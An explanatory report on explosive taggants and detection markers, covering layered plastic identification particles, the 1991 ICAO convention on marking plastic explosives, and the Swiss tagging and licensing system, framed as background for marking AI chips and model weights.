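# Explosive taggants and detection markers, and what they suggest for marking AI chips and model weights

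## What are explosive taggants, and how are they read?

An explosive taggant is a substance or coded particle that a manufacturer mixes into an explosive so that others can later find the explosive or trace its source. Military and civilian agencies have studied the idea since the 1960s. The United States ran a large trial in the late 1970s, Switzerland has required taggants in blasting explosives since 1980, and a 1991 convention requires its member states to have plastic explosives marked. The word seems to come from Microtaggant, the trade name of a layered plastic particle made by the American company Microtrace. Pharma Manufacturing's *Tuning In to Taggants* cites the American Heritage Dictionary for this origin. Comparable proposals now exist for AI chips and for model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model.

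### Detection markers and identification taggants

The word "taggant" refers to two different tools. A detection marker, which the 1991 convention calls a detection agent, is a substance that lets an instrument or a dog find an explosive before anyone uses it. It needs no code and doesn't have to survive the explosion, because its only purpose is to reveal that an explosive is present. An identification taggant is a coded material that identifies the explosive's maker and period of manufacture. It has to survive the explosion in readable form so that investigators can use it after a blast.

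A few early proposals would have used one mark for both detection and identification. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Taggant Research Review* (1980), written for the US Congress, discusses adding small amounts of radioactive isotopes, which are easy to detect and varied enough to form a code. The office doubted that the public would accept radioactive dynamite and worried about the workers who would handle it every day. From then on, the two kinds of mark developed separately.

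The smell of household gas is an everyday detection marker. Natural gas has little smell of its own. According to NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, it built up unnoticed in a school in New London, Texas, in March 1937 and ignited when an employee switched on an electric sander. *Meter-type Gas Odorizer*, from the engineering society ASME, gives the death toll as 294. Texas then required gas companies to add a malodorant, and the practice became standard in the industry. The usual additive is a mercaptan, which smells of rotten eggs. The federal rule, quoted in NFPA Journal's *Looking Back... Undetected* (2010), requires with few exceptions that a person with a normal sense of smell can readily notice the gas at one-fifth of its lower explosive limit, the lowest concentration in air at which it can ignite. The odorant does not help anyone find out afterwards whose gas it was.

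Explosives are harder to mark in this way because the vapour has to escape from a package that may have spent years in storage. The Office of Technology Assessment wanted a vapour that ordinary goods do not give off, that escapes fast enough for a sensor to detect, and that lasts five to ten years. The American programme screened about 180 candidates in the laboratory and chose five perfluorocarbons, very stable compounds of carbon and fluorine, held in microscopic capsules. One instrument meant to detect them, the ion mobility spectrometer, draws in air, charges its molecules electrically and times how long they take to drift down a tube against a stream of gas. The marker's molecules can be distinguished from common gases because they drift more slowly. In 1980 no sensor had been shown to detect the marker in the field at the required few parts per trillion. The 1991 convention adopted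 a simpler method, mixing volatile chemicals such as DMNB into the explosive itself.

### The explosives in question

Detection markers exist mainly because plastic explosives, which are mouldable or flexible high explosives, give off so little vapour of their own. According to figures reprinted by the Office of Technology Assessment, air in equilibrium with ethylene glycol dinitrate, an ingredient of many dynamites, holds about 37 parts per million of its vapour at 25 °C. For RDX, the main ingredient of the plastic explosive C-4, the figure is about 2 parts per trillion, nearly twenty million times less.

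The arguments over identification taggants concern other materials, which are made in far larger quantities. Cap-sensitive explosives are high explosives, such as dynamite, that an ordinary detonator can set off. The National Research Council's *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings* (1998) put them at less than 5 percent of the 5 billion pounds of explosives that American industry produced in 1995. They were reportedly used in only a small percentage of criminal bombings, but in a greater percentage of those that killed or injured someone. Blasting agents are cheap bulk explosives, usually based on ammonium nitrate, that need a stronger explosive to set them off. Bombers seldom use them, but have done so with terrible effect, as in Oklahoma City in 1995. Blasting agents are made in such large volumes that, the Office of Technology Assessment had estimated, including them would make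 a tagging programme cost about ten times as much.

Gunpowder and fertilizer also reach people outside the blasting trade. Black powder and smokeless powder are firearm propellants that hobbyists buy to load their own ammunition, and both often turn up in pipe bombs. They normally burn very fast instead of detonating, so a pipe bomb frequently throws out unburned grains of smokeless powder that a laboratory can examine without any taggant. Farmers buy fertilizer-grade ammonium nitrate, which is not meant to explode, but a bomber can make a blasting agent from it. A government therefore has to decide whether to mark the fertilizer too, even though it has many legitimate users.

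### The layered plastic particle

Since 1970, American makers of cap-sensitive explosives have printed each cartridge with a date-shift code, which identifies the maker and the date and shift of manufacture. The cartridge wrapper seldom survives a detonation, so an identification taggant puts a similar code in the explosive itself.

The taggant design that has had most of the testing and use is an irregular chip of hard plastic with several coloured layers. 3M developed it in the 1970s, and Microtrace has developed it further since 1985. The version used in the American trial was about 0.4 mm across and 0.12 mm thick; an interim report by the National Academies gives 0.6 to 1.1 mm for a later version. The order of the coloured layers is the code. Pharma Manufacturing shows a sample with layers in the order black, white, red, white, red, white, fluorescent green. The manufacturer uses one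 sequence for a given batch or period of production and keeps a record of it.

The chip is a speck of plastic, so its two outer layers are designed to help investigators find it in the wreckage of a building. One contains iron powder, which lets a magnet lift the chip out of the dust. The other glows under an ultraviolet lamp. Once an examiner has isolated a chip, they can read its colours with an ordinary microscope. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that police could in theory do all of this at the scene, but it expected most bombings to need some separation in a laboratory. The Swiss have since come to prefer doing all of it in the laboratory.

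A well-designed plastic particle can survive a detonation because the extreme conditions at the detonation front, around 3,000 °C and a million pounds per square inch, last only a very short time. National Research Council members who visited the Swiss forensic service in 1997 learned that when the chips crack, they tend to crack across the layers, so each piece keeps the full sequence. The coarser grade contains about 3 million particles per pound. At a dose of 0.05 percent by weight, a pound of explosive would carry about 1,500 copies of the same code, and investigators need only a handful.

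The supply of codes is large. The Microtrace particle used in Switzerland has nine layers in seven colours. If any colour could go anywhere, there would be at most 7^9 = 40,353,607 sequences. Real coding rules reduce this. Two neighbouring layers of the same colour would look like one thick layer, so every layer after the first has one colour fewer to choose from. 3M set out the resulting formula in its patent, *Method of tagging with color-coded microparticles*. For C colours and n layers it is

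C × (C − 1)^(n − 1)

which for seven colours and nine layers gives 7 × 6^8 = 11,757,312. A loose chip can also lie either way up. Unless some layer shows the reader where to begin, a sequence and its mirror image count as one code, and the total drops by about half, to some 5.9 million.

Colours that are hard to tell apart further reduce the number of usable codes. *A Report on the Detection and Identification of Explosives by Tagging* (Peterson, 1981) gives the palette as ten colours, for which the formula would allow nearly 48 million eight-layer codes. For the eight-layer particle of the American trial, the Office of Technology Assessment counted about 6 million, after excluding easily confused neighbouring colours and applying other restrictions. That is still a large number, and in practice the burden on the factory limits how detailed a code can be, because workers have to change taggants,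 keep batches apart and record everything. The National Research Council observed that more specific codes are more useful to investigators but correspondingly more expensive for manufacturers.

Westinghouse made a rival particle, a ceramic grain containing a selection from ten rare-earth compounds, each of which glows at its own wavelength. Unlike the layers in the plastic chip, the compounds had no order, so the code depended only on which ones were present. Ten compounds give 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, or 3,072 with a choice of three phosphors to help searchers spot the grain, which agrees with the Office of Technology Assessment's figure of about 3,000. The grain survived blasts better than the plastic chip, and any fragment of it held the full code. However, it was gritty, which can make an explosive more sensitive unless every grain has a protective coating. Westinghouse withdrew from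 the trial over its liability if a coating failed.

That risk is why a taggant must meet so many requirements. It must not change the explosive's safety or performance, in storage or in use. It must not poison workers, spoil the stone or minerals the explosive helps to mine, or accumulate in the environment. It should also be hard to separate from the explosive. No taggant meets this last requirement perfectly. A determined bomber can remove a taggant or avoid tagged material altogether, although the National Research Council judged that removing the Microtrace particle would take significant time and resources.

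### Codes in one particle and codes in a mixture

A single plastic chip or ceramic grain contains the entire code. The National Research Council's *Black and Smokeless Powders* (1998) calls such designs Class I, and calls designs that use a mixture as the code Class II. For a Class II taggant, a manufacturer might add glass beads of several sizes, or several chemicals, and the code would be which of them are present and in what proportions.

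Mixing batches can corrupt a code based on bead ratios. Suppose one batch contains red and blue beads in the ratio 2:1 and another in the ratio 1:2. If equal amounts of the two are mixed, in a shop or in the rubble, the examiner finds a ratio of 1:1, which matches neither batch and may be the code of a third. If the batches had contained layered chips instead, the examiner would find two kinds of chip, could read both, and would learn that both batches were present.

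An explosion can also distort the ratio of components in a mixture, even when no batches have mixed, because the components may burn or decay at different rates. Measuring a ratio also requires a statistically sound sample from a scene where the investigator has little control over what is left, whereas one intact taggant chip gives the whole code. These weaknesses come from the design rather than the chemistry, since practically any mixture becomes a single-particle code if the maker seals its components together in one capsule. Very small beads that cling to a grain of powder behave in much the same way.

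### Isotopic and biological taggants

By the late 1990s several companies were offering marks far smaller than a plastic chip. An isotopic taggant is a chemical already found in the explosive, or one very like it, in which a heavier stable isotope replaces some of the atoms, such as deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen. Because it behaves almost exactly like the original and a few parts per million are enough, the National Research Council expected it to have little effect on safety. Reading the code takes an expensive mass spectrometer, which sorts molecules by their mass. A biological taggant uses a molecule such as a short strand of DNA, whose sequence is the code. A laboratory can copy a tiny trace of it until there is enough to read.

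Both types already had commercial uses. Isotag marked gasoline, and Biocode, whose method uses antibodies that recognise a chemical tag, marked fuels, inks and pharmaceuticals against counterfeiting. Tags in these products don't have to survive a detonation, and in 1998 there was little evidence that they could. Isotag reported that it had recovered its code after exploding a ton of ammonium nitrate and fuel oil, but the National Research Council could not tell whether the test had been severe enough to settle the matter. DNA raised a concern about heat, because such a small, delicate molecule heats through almost instantly. Innovative Biosystems, which made the DNA taggant, told the gunpowder committee that the strands had survived burning, simulated explosions and shotgun blasts, according to the National Research Council's summary of vendор presentations. How long the strands would persist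 in the environment, and how easily they would turn up where they did not belong, had not been fully studied.

These were vendors' claims. Of the proposed taggants, only the layered particle had undergone extensive blast testing by 1998. It is still sold, and Microtrace's *Forensic Explosives Marking for Post-Blast Identification and Liability Reduction* advertises more than 40 years of use in Switzerland.

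### From a particle to a buyer

To trace an explosive to its buyers, investigators need a mark that survives the blast, a recovered sample of it, someone with the equipment to read it, and records that link the code to buyers. The plastic chip survives the blast and is easy to read. Recovery depends on the scene, and a recovered chip may not have come from the bomb. The National Research Council gives the example of gypsum. If a quarry blasts it with tagged explosive and some taggants survive the processing into wallboard, they will be in the rubble of any bombed building that has such walls. This cross-contamination is a greater danger with bulk ammonium nitrate than with packaged explosives.

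Tracing a taggant to a buyer requires sales records, however good the taggant is. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), the US agency that traces explosives, studied the Swiss programme in the 1990s. Swiss officials told ATF that taggants always led them to the manufacturer and the time of manufacture, but not always to the distributor or the buyer. Even without sales records, a match between taggants from a bomb scene and those in powder from a suspect's house is circumstantial evidence.

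The gunpowder committee used an invented case to show what records add. A laboratory identifies the brand of powder in a bomb, but eight shops in the area have sold thousands of pounds of it within a year. A clerk recognises a photograph of a man with a possible motive but cannot say which powder he bought, and the police probably cannot get a warrant to search his home. In a second version, the powder contains a taggant that shows its date of manufacture. Only 100 pounds with that code went to the area, to two shops whose registers list three buyers, one of whom has a motive. A magistrate might well grant the warrant. This version works only because the shops kept registers, which few states required for small amounts of powder. The registers identify the last legal purchaser, who may or may not be the bomber, since the powder could have been stolen or diverted after the sale.

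## How does the 1991 convention make plastic explosives detectable?

The 1991 convention requires governments to stop anyone on their territory from making plastic explosive without a volatile additive, such as DMNB, that makes it detectable. Governments must also dispose of older, unmarked stock by fixed dates.

### From Lockerbie to Montreal

On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie, killing all 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. British investigators concluded that the bomber had hidden plastic explosive in a portable radio cassette player. The explosive was Semtex, made at Semtín in Czechoslovakia. On the day of the bombing, police in London found about 48 kilograms of Semtex in a flat, some of it divided into charges (Piera Valdés, *Preliminary Report of the Rapporteur of the Legal Committee*, 2025). Valdés is an aviation lawyer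 whom the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations civil aviation agency, appointed to review the convention. Less than a year after Lockerbie, a similar device in checked luggage destroyed UTA flight 772 over the Sahara.

ICAO's governing Council called for an international marking scheme in January 1989, and in March a group of specialists concluded that an additive could make plastic explosives detectable. On 14 June, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 635, which urged ICAO to intensify its work on a marking regime for plastic and sheet explosives. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* (2010) describes the resolution as unanimous. That autumn the United Kingdom, which had suffered the attack, and Czechoslovakia, which had made the explosive, jointly proposed a treaty.

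A diplomatic conference met in Montreal from 12 February 1991 and adopted the convention by consensus on 1 March. Forty-one states signed it that day. Most international treaties take five to ten years to negotiate, and Piera Valdés found no other ICAO treaty that states concluded so fast.

The negotiators gained speed by keeping the treaty narrow. Several states wanted it to cover other explosives, and some wanted methods for identifying the manufacturer. The United States, the Soviet Union, China, France, Japan and five others objected that the specialists had tested only plastic and sheet explosives, and that a wider treaty would endanger the progress already made. The legal scholar John Augustin, whom Piera Valdés quotes, concluded that the negotiators had put early entry into force ahead of possible gains in long-term effectiveness. The negotiators also rejected a proposal to create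 new international crimes, so the treaty sets out what governments must do about explosives and leaves the prosecution of bombers to other conventions.

### What the treaty covers and what it bans

The treaty defines a plastic explosive as a mixture that is malleable or flexible at room temperature and contains both a binder and at least one high explosive whose vapour pressure in pure form is below 10⁻⁴ pascals at 25 °C. Vapour pressure is the pressure that a substance's vapour reaches in a closed container, and it measures how readily the substance evaporates. The treaty lists RDX, PETN and HMX as examples of high explosives. A rigid block of RDX falls outside the definition, although it gives off no more vapour than a mouldable one.

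The first four articles of ICAO's *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* set out the main duties. Each party must prohibit and prevent the manufacture of unmarked plastic explosives on its territory and their movement into or out of the country. Military and police authorities may still move unmarked explosives across borders for purposes consistent with the treaty, such as a joint exercise.

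For older stock, the deadlines run from the date the treaty enters into force for each state. Civilian holders have three years to use up unmarked explosive, destroy it, mark it or make it permanently ineffective. Military and police authorities have fifteen years to do the same. In the meantime, the government must keep the material under strict control so that nobody diverts it. If unmarked explosive turns up that was not part of these known stocks, the government must have it destroyed as soon as possible.

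The treaty has two kinds of exemption. Laboratories may make or hold limited quantities of unmarked explosive for research, forensic work, and training and testing in explosives detection. The larger exemption is for weapons. Explosive that was already an integral part of a shell, missile, mine or other authorised military device when the treaty took effect for a state may stay there unmarked indefinitely. Producer states could also fill new weapons with unmarked explosive for three more years. Old munitions can therefore lawfully contain unmarked plastic explosive long after the fifteen years have run out.

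### Why a volatile additive helps

A vapour detector or a dog samples air, so its chance of detecting a substance depends on how much of it has escaped into the air. The treaty's limit of 10⁻⁴ pascals corresponds to about one part per billion at normal atmospheric pressure. RDX's 2 parts per trillion correspond to about 2 × 10⁻⁷ pascals, some 500 times less than the limit. Ethylene glycol dinitrate (EGDN), one of the detection agents on the treaty's list, reaches 37 parts per million, or nearly 4 pascals.

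An additive gives off less vapour when it is diluted in another material. As a first approximation, Raoult's law gives

vapour pressure of the agent in the mixture ≈ x × vapour pressure of the pure agent

where x is the agent's share of the molecules. The treaty's minimum for EGDN is 0.2 percent by mass. In a mixture with RDX, that is about 3 molecules in every 1,000. The expected vapour is then 0.003 × 37 parts per million, or roughly 0.1 parts per million, which is still about 50,000 times what RDX alone would give off.

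This estimate is reliable only to an order of magnitude, because the law describes ideal mixtures and a plastic explosive is not one. The binder may hold the agent back, and the agent has to escape from the block and pass through any packaging. Even if these effects cut the agent's vapour by 99 percent, there would still be several hundred times more of it than of RDX vapour. Experience with dynamite supports this. British officials told the National Research Council in 1997 that terrorists had at first used commercial explosives, which were easy to detect partly because they contained EGDN.

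The treaty also requires manufacturers to spread the agent evenly through the product. If someone cuts a block into small charges, as the owners of the Semtex in the London flat had done, each piece still contains the agent.

### The list of agents and its two amendments

A Technical Annex, which forms part of the treaty, lists the agents and their minimum concentrations. The table compares the 1991 list, reprinted in the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* (1995), with the list in force since 2005.

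| Detection agent | Minimum in 1991 (percent by mass) | Minimum since 19 December 2005 (percent by mass) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethylene glycol dinitrate (EGDN) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2,3-dimethyl-2,3-dinitrobutane (DMNB) | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| para-mononitrotoluene (p-MNT) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ortho-mononitrotoluene (o-MNT) | 0.5 | deleted on 27 March 2002 |

A manufacturer needs only one of these agents. If a product's normal recipe already contains enough of one, the product counts as marked under the treaty. For example, the National Research Council's delegation visited a Swiss factory whose plastic explosive already contained EGDN. Switzerland and the United States both chose DMNB for military and sheet explosives, and the Swiss considered p-MNT for commercial plastic explosives.

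The 2002 amendment removed o-MNT, which has the same chemical formula as p-MNT but a different arrangement of atoms. The 2005 amendment raised the minimum for DMNB tenfold, from 1 gram to 10 grams per kilogram of explosive. ICAO's *Administrative Package for Ratification of or Accession to the Convention* records both changes without giving reasons. The vapour calculation suggests a reason for the DMNB increase. Ten times as much agent should give off nearly ten times as much vapour, and should also leave more in the explosive after years in storage. Detection depends on the agent evaporating, so the amount left in the explosive falls over time. The American researchers of the 1970s had tried to slow this loss with microcapsules. The treaty's minimum applies only at the time of manufacture, with no requirement for how much must remain ten years later.

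Both amendments followed a procedure that the negotiators had designed to be quick. A commission of 15 to 19 explosives experts, appointed by ICAO's Council for three-year terms, recommends a change to the annex. After consulting the parties, the Council can propose the change to them. If fewer than five parties object in writing within 90 days, the change counts as adopted, and it normally takes effect 180 days later. The deletion of o-MNT was adopted this way on 27 September 2001 and took effect six months later.

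The rest of the treaty has no such shortcut. Japan wanted a clause on how to amend it, but the conference left the matter to the general law of treaties, partly to avoid confusion with the procedure for the annex. This has made the treaty's narrow scope hard to change. In 2001, ICAO's Assembly asked for studies on marking explosives other than plastic ones. Twenty years later the expert commission noted that aviation faced a wider range of explosives, but the treaty still covers only plastic ones.

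The commission has had little to do, and it did not meet between 2010 and 2021. In March 2024 the Council judged that the commission had fulfilled its original role, according to ICAO's *Review of the Role of the International Explosives Technical Commission* (2024). ICAO's *Provisional Agenda of the 40th Session of the Legal Committee* (2026), for the session of 26 to 30 October 2026, includes the question of whether to abolish the commission or give it a new task.

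### Parties, old stocks and compliance

The convention has 156 parties, of which 25 have declared that they produce plastic explosives. These producers include the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, India and both successor states of Czechoslovakia. According to ICAO's official list of parties, *Convention sur le marquage des explosifs plastiques et en feuilles*, Israel and Pakistan signed in 1991 but have not ratified. China took part in the negotiations but is not a party, although the treaty applies in Hong Kong. Iran and North Korea do not appear on the list.

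Each party's deadlines can be calculated from the same list. For the first 35 parties, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France, the fifteen years for military and police stocks ended on 21 June 2013. Russia joined later than any other declared producer, and its period ended in November 2022. Nine parties, none of them producers, still have time left, and the last deadline is Sierra Leone's, in December 2034. Under the convention, the producer states should therefore have no unmarked plastic explosive left apart from what is in old weapons or in laboratories.

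Nobody outside those states checks whether this is true. ICAO cannot inspect factories, monitor stockpiles or confirm that a state has destroyed its unmarked material. Piera Valdés contrasts this with the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose organisation carries out on-site inspections. The explosives treaty calls for parties to keep ICAO's Council informed of what they have done to implement it, and depends on their willingness and ability to do so. Some lack the means. When Andorra joined in 2006, it declared that it had no infrastructure to control imported explosives effectively, and promised to buy only from other parties.

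A treaty of this kind also needs national laws, since a government can hardly stop a factory from making unmarked explosive without them. The latest figures Piera Valdés could find are from 2000, when only 50 states, about a quarter of ICAO's members, had passed laws to carry out its aviation security treaties. He concludes that implementation of the explosives convention has probably remained just as limited. The evidence for this is weak, because the figure covers the aviation security treaties together and dates from a time when fewer than half of today's parties had joined this one. It is a reason to doubt that all 156 parties that have ratified the convention have working systems of control, but it can't be used to estimate how many do. The 25 states that make the material matter most, and an overall average is weak evidence about them.

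Even a well-organised country can be slow to eliminate its old stock. Switzerland ratified the convention in 1995, but when the National Research Council's members visited two years later, it had not yet added a detection marker to its existing military explosives. The Swiss estimated that this would cost 3 million Swiss francs, about 2 million dollars at the time, and they still had until 2013. Piera Valdés thinks fifteen years may have been far too long to allow. Throughout that time, a thief or a corrupt official in any party's army could have supplied explosive that a marker-based search would miss.

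### Evidence from detection and from attacks

Piera Valdés credits the convention with substantially reducing unmarked stocks and closing a gap in aviation security. He gives no figures for stocks, detections or attacks, and says he is no expert on explosives. In 2021 the expert commission sought better evidence through a survey of how well the parties had carried out the treaty and how well their screening equipment detected unmarked plastic explosives. The answers were too poor to support any conclusion. The commission then favoured an independent study, but ICAO's Council decided in March 2024 not to pursue one, citing limited resources and more pressing priorities. None of these reviews isolates the treaty's effect on bombing or detection.

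The chemistry gives good reason to think that a marked explosive is easier to detect than the same explosive unmarked. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies states that commercial vapour detectors, particle detectors and dogs can all find the agents. But searches at borders and airports also have to avoid stopping many innocent people. As part of an ICAO experiment, the Swiss put detection markers into emulsion explosives, a type used in blasting. According to the National Research Council, the searches then picked out explosives workers and people taking heart medicine, but no criminals. The workers presumably carried traces from their jobs. The heart patients were probably taking nitroglycerin or a related drug, which is chemically close to EGDN.

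The trial shows that a positive reading needs a second check, and that an agent is more useful the less often it occurs on innocent people. It doesn't show that markers fail to work, since perhaps no bomber passed the detectors while it ran, and emulsion explosives are far more common in ordinary industry than plastic ones. The Swiss also described two people who had entered the country with plastic explosives strapped to their bodies. Officers caught them because of their suspicious behavior, without help from any detector.

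British defence officials raised wider doubts when the same American delegation visited London in April 1997. They accepted ICAO's markers for military plastic explosives but saw little value in any others. They expected better detectors to make markers less relevant, and Britain was concentrating on finding traces of the explosives themselves. They also thought that a country might need two types of detector, one for marked explosives and one for unmarked, and that markers would be hard to use against vehicle bombs. They asked, political expedience aside, "What do you do with the information provided?"

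By June 2022 the expert commission acknowledged that detection methods at airports around the world relied only partly on the detection agents. Piera Valdés reports a belief within ICAO that newer equipment can identify unmarked plastic explosives as well as commercial and homemade ones. If so, the agents have become one aid among several at a modern checkpoint. According to ICAO, however, the commission added that police and forensic services may depend on the agents partly or even totally. The agents may still determine whether a search team finds an explosive when it has a dog or a simple vapour detector but no advanced scanner.

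The worry about unmarked explosives has also proved sound, since screeners have to look for homemade mixtures that no treaty can mark. It is less clear whether this requires two machines, because one instrument can detect several substances, and a marker can be one of them. The officials' question about what to do with a reading is easier to answer at an airport, where staff can hold back a suitcase and open it, than on a road, where a vehicle bomb may already be beside its target when a detector responds.

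Piera Valdés reports that since 1991 bombers have shifted towards improvised devices made from chemicals that also have legitimate uses. The treaty might have contributed by making factory-made plastic explosive riskier to carry. British officials described a similar change in the Irish Republican Army's campaign, but that shift was away from commercial explosives and began well before the treaty took effect. They believed that their controls on buying and storing such explosives had forced the bombers to make their own. Aviation security rules also changed greatly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If attack data showed a fall in the use of plastic explosives, the fall would therefore have several possible causes, and the marker's effect would be hard to isolate.

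The shift also limits what the treaty can achieve in future. A detection marker works only on explosives from a factory that follows the rules. The treaty can hinder someone who steals or buys plastic explosive, but not someone who makes a different explosive at home.

### Why governments and manufacturers accepted the marker

A common explanation for the treaty's success is that plastic explosives have few producers and a small market, the additive is cheap, and every country wanted safe air travel. Some of these points have better evidence than others.

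The evidence is strongest for the shared interest in aviation. The United Kingdom and Czechoslovakia sponsored the treaty together, the Soviet Union and the United States took the same side on its scope, and the UN Secretary-General opened the conference in person, as at no other ICAO treaty conference. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, considered the treaty's scope a satisfactory starting point. Two airliners had been lost within a year, and every state with an airline could imagine losing one too.

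Only 25 of the convention's 156 parties have declared themselves producers, so most governments were promising to regulate an industry they did not have. The treaty could enter into force only after 35 states had ratified it, including at least five producers. According to ICAO's list, Switzerland became the fifth producer to ratify in April 1995. Slow ratification in general then delayed the treaty for three more years, until Ghana became the 35th state to ratify in April 1998 and brought it into force on 21 June. By then 11 producers had joined, including the United States, which had written the marking duty into its own law in 1996.

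Swiss figures suggest that civilian plastic explosives are a tiny part of the blasting trade. One Swiss factory that National Research Council members visited made about 6 tons of plastic explosive a year, while the country used 4,000 to 5,000 tons of commercial explosives. The 6 tons excludes the output of a second Swiss company and leaves out the military, which is a major user everywhere. A rule on plastic explosives would therefore affect few private customers, and much of the remaining cost would fall on defence ministries, whose governments had negotiated the treaty.

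Cost is the least certain of the four. A low cost to manufacturers is plausible, because marking takes at most 10 grams of agent per kilogram of explosive and products that already contained enough EGDN needed none added, but this doesn't show what manufacturers actually paid. The Swiss estimate of 3 million francs suggests that dealing with old military stock cost more, though the treaty gave governments fifteen years to do it and let them use up the material in routine training.

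These concessions probably helped the treaty as much as the additive's low cost did. Governments kept their existing weapons as they were, accepted no inspectors and got long deadlines. Manufacturers had to add one ingredient, but didn't have to change codes between batches or keep new sales records.

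## Do Swiss identification taggants help to solve bombings?

Swiss investigators think taggants help to solve bombings. Between 1984 and 1994, the authorities solved 44.4 percent of the cases that involved tagged explosive and 16.2 percent of the rest, according to figures that six members of the National Research Council collected in Zurich in April 1997. The gap is too wide to be chance, but taggants may not explain it, because the two groups of cases differed in much more than the presence of a taggant.

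### Licences, locks and taggants in one law

In the 1970s, Swiss farmers and building firms did not have to lock up their explosives, although most other countries had required secure storage since about 1880. In February 1970, a bomb brought down a Swissair flight shortly after it left Zurich. Later in the decade, opponents of nuclear power used high explosives to attack an information centre and many power pylons. Neighbouring Germany had a severe terrorist problem, and Switzerland drew criticism for its lax rules.

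The Federal Law on Explosive Materials followed on 25 March 1977, and its implementing ordinance on 26 March 1980. Besides requiring taggants, the new rules made everyone who bought or used explosives take a course, pass an examination and hold a licence. At the time of the American visit, a course cost 900 to 2,500 Swiss francs, and the expense had led many farmers to give up blasting. Users also had to keep their explosives in a locked magazine or, for small amounts, a locked box. The storage rule reduced the number of explosives retailers from 200 or 300 to fewer than 50, as intended.

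A buyer of explosives first went to the police of the canton, the Swiss equivalent of a state or province, with a licence and a request form that gave the purpose and date of the blasting. If the police approved, the buyer took the form to a retailer in the same canton. The retailer then sent the police a slip with the customer's name, the material and the amount. The buyer had to return anything left over after the stated date.

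The Schweizerischer Bundesrat's *SprstV* (2000), the Swiss federal explosives ordinance, sets the current rules. Its version of 1 January 2024 still combines taggants, controls on buyers and users, and storage rules. Article 18 requires an identification taggant spread evenly through the explosive. A central office for explosives approves the substance and the dose, decides how makers must use it and carries out checks. Importers must state the taggant's code when they apply for a permit. Candidates for the blasting examination need a certificate of reliability from their local police, and a permit to buy explosives lasts a year, or three months for small users. A seller's concrete storehouse must have outer walls at least 15 centimetres thick.

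### What carries no taggant

The taggant requirement covers factory-made blasting explosives: dynamites, slurries, water gels, ready-mixed ammonium nitrate and fuel oil, and black powder for blasting. It applies to imports but not exports. The *Sprengstoffgesetz*, the law on which the ordinance is based, excludes gases and vapours that explode only when they mix with air, and explosive intermediates that form during the manufacture of other products.

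Other exemptions matter more to a bomb investigator. Fireworks, fertilizer, smokeless powder and black powder for sport shooting carry no taggant. Fertilizer is unmarked even when a farmer illegally uses it to blow up a tree stump. Explosives that a blasting crew mixes on site are also exempt. fedpol's *Sprengmittelliste Teil 1* (2026), the federal police's list of explosives, includes three pumped emulsions that are exempt for this reason. The risk of theft is probably small, since the finished explosive goes almost directly into the borehole.

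Military explosives are the remaining large exemption. The army strongly opposed taggants, and officials told the Americans that criminals had never made much use of stolen military material. The current ordinance still exempts explosives meant for the army or the police from the identification requirement, but it requires a detection agent in their plastic explosives, as the 1991 convention does.

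### The code at the factory

In 1997 Swiss makers and importers could choose among three taggants: the nine-layer Microtrace particle; HF6, a Swiss version with five layers; and Explotracer, an orange chunk of polyethylene containing iron particles, fluorescent markers and rare-earth compounds. A microscope was not enough to read Explotracer, so the laboratory also had to measure its melting point to tell which of two grades of polyethylene it was, and then use X-rays to identify the rare earth. Explotracer was cheaper than the others but offered fewer codes. It also survived explosions less well, so makers had to add more of it and could not use it in plastic explosives.

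Dynamite and ammonium nitrate explosives usually contained 0.025 percent taggant by weight, half the concentration used in the United States. Plastic explosives contained 0.05 percent because fewer particles survive their greater heat, and some products contained as much as 0.1 percent. At 0.025 percent, 100 grams of explosive contain about 165 particles of the size the Swiss use. In one test of new batches, the forensic laboratory in Zurich set off a 100-gram charge above a plastic sheet and required ten particles, about 6 percent of those in the charge, to land within the central square metre.

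The Swiss authorities at first required a separate code for each product and batch, so that a particle would identify the type of explosive and where and when it was made. Manufacturers could not do this accurately and often ended up with two codes in one product. After two years the authorities dropped the requirement. Each manufacturer then used a single code for everything it made, and changed it about every six months or after 150 to 300 tons of production. The National Research Council pointed out that batch coding had proved impractical even in a country with three manufacturers and few products.

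This compromise made the code much less specific. If a manufacturer changes its code after 150 tons, 750,000 cartridges of 200 grams can contain identical particles. The code also no longer distinguishes dynamite from an ammonium nitrate explosive made in the same factory, so the laboratory has to work out the type from chemical residues. Importers could bring in 10 to 15 tons under one code and change it with the next shipment, so an imported explosive could have a more specific code than a Swiss one.

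Whenever a manufacturer changed its code or introduced a product, it sent a sample of each affected explosive to Zurich. The laboratory extracted some particles, compared them with the manufacturer's records and stored the sample for 15 years. It accepted one wrong particle in ten, because particles with the old code can remain in the factory after a change.

### From the crater to the prosecutor

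The laboratory belonged to the Scientific Research Service, whose 15 staff did the forensic work on explosives for the whole country. After a large bombing, the service's scientists asked to come to the scene, where they followed a standard procedure for collecting debris. Police officers did not search for taggants.

The scientists concentrated on the crater. A blast throws heavy objects such as timer parts far away, but the low pressure that follows draws light material back in, including scraps of wrapping and taggants. The scientists took samples within three to five metres of the centre and vacuumed the centre itself. They sieved the debris into four sizes and passed a magnet over the finest. They put what the magnet picked up into a dense salt solution, in which the plastic taggants float. An examiner then read the taggants' codes, while colleagues analysed the chemical residues of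 the explosive.

If the examiners found fewer than ten taggants, they concluded that the bomber had used an untagged explosive, such as fireworks, military or homemade material, or old stock. This threshold makes sense as a safeguard against stray particles from earlier blasting nearby or a mistake at the factory. However, a small bomb made with tagged dynamite could leave fewer than ten particles at the scene, and the laboratory would then class it as untagged.

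When there were enough particles, the service compared the code with its records and stored samples, then asked the manufacturer who had bought the explosives with that code. It sent its report to the cantonal police, who could use it to look for suspects or pass it to prosecutors. The retailers' slips did not record the code or the date of manufacture, so the search could produce a list of everyone who had bought that manufacturer's product from a given shop over a period of months. The laboratory kept its samples for 15 years, but manufacturers and retailers had to keep records for only five. If the dynamite was eight years old, an examiner could still read the code, but the list of buyers might no longer exist. The scientists assumed that most firms kept their records longer than required.

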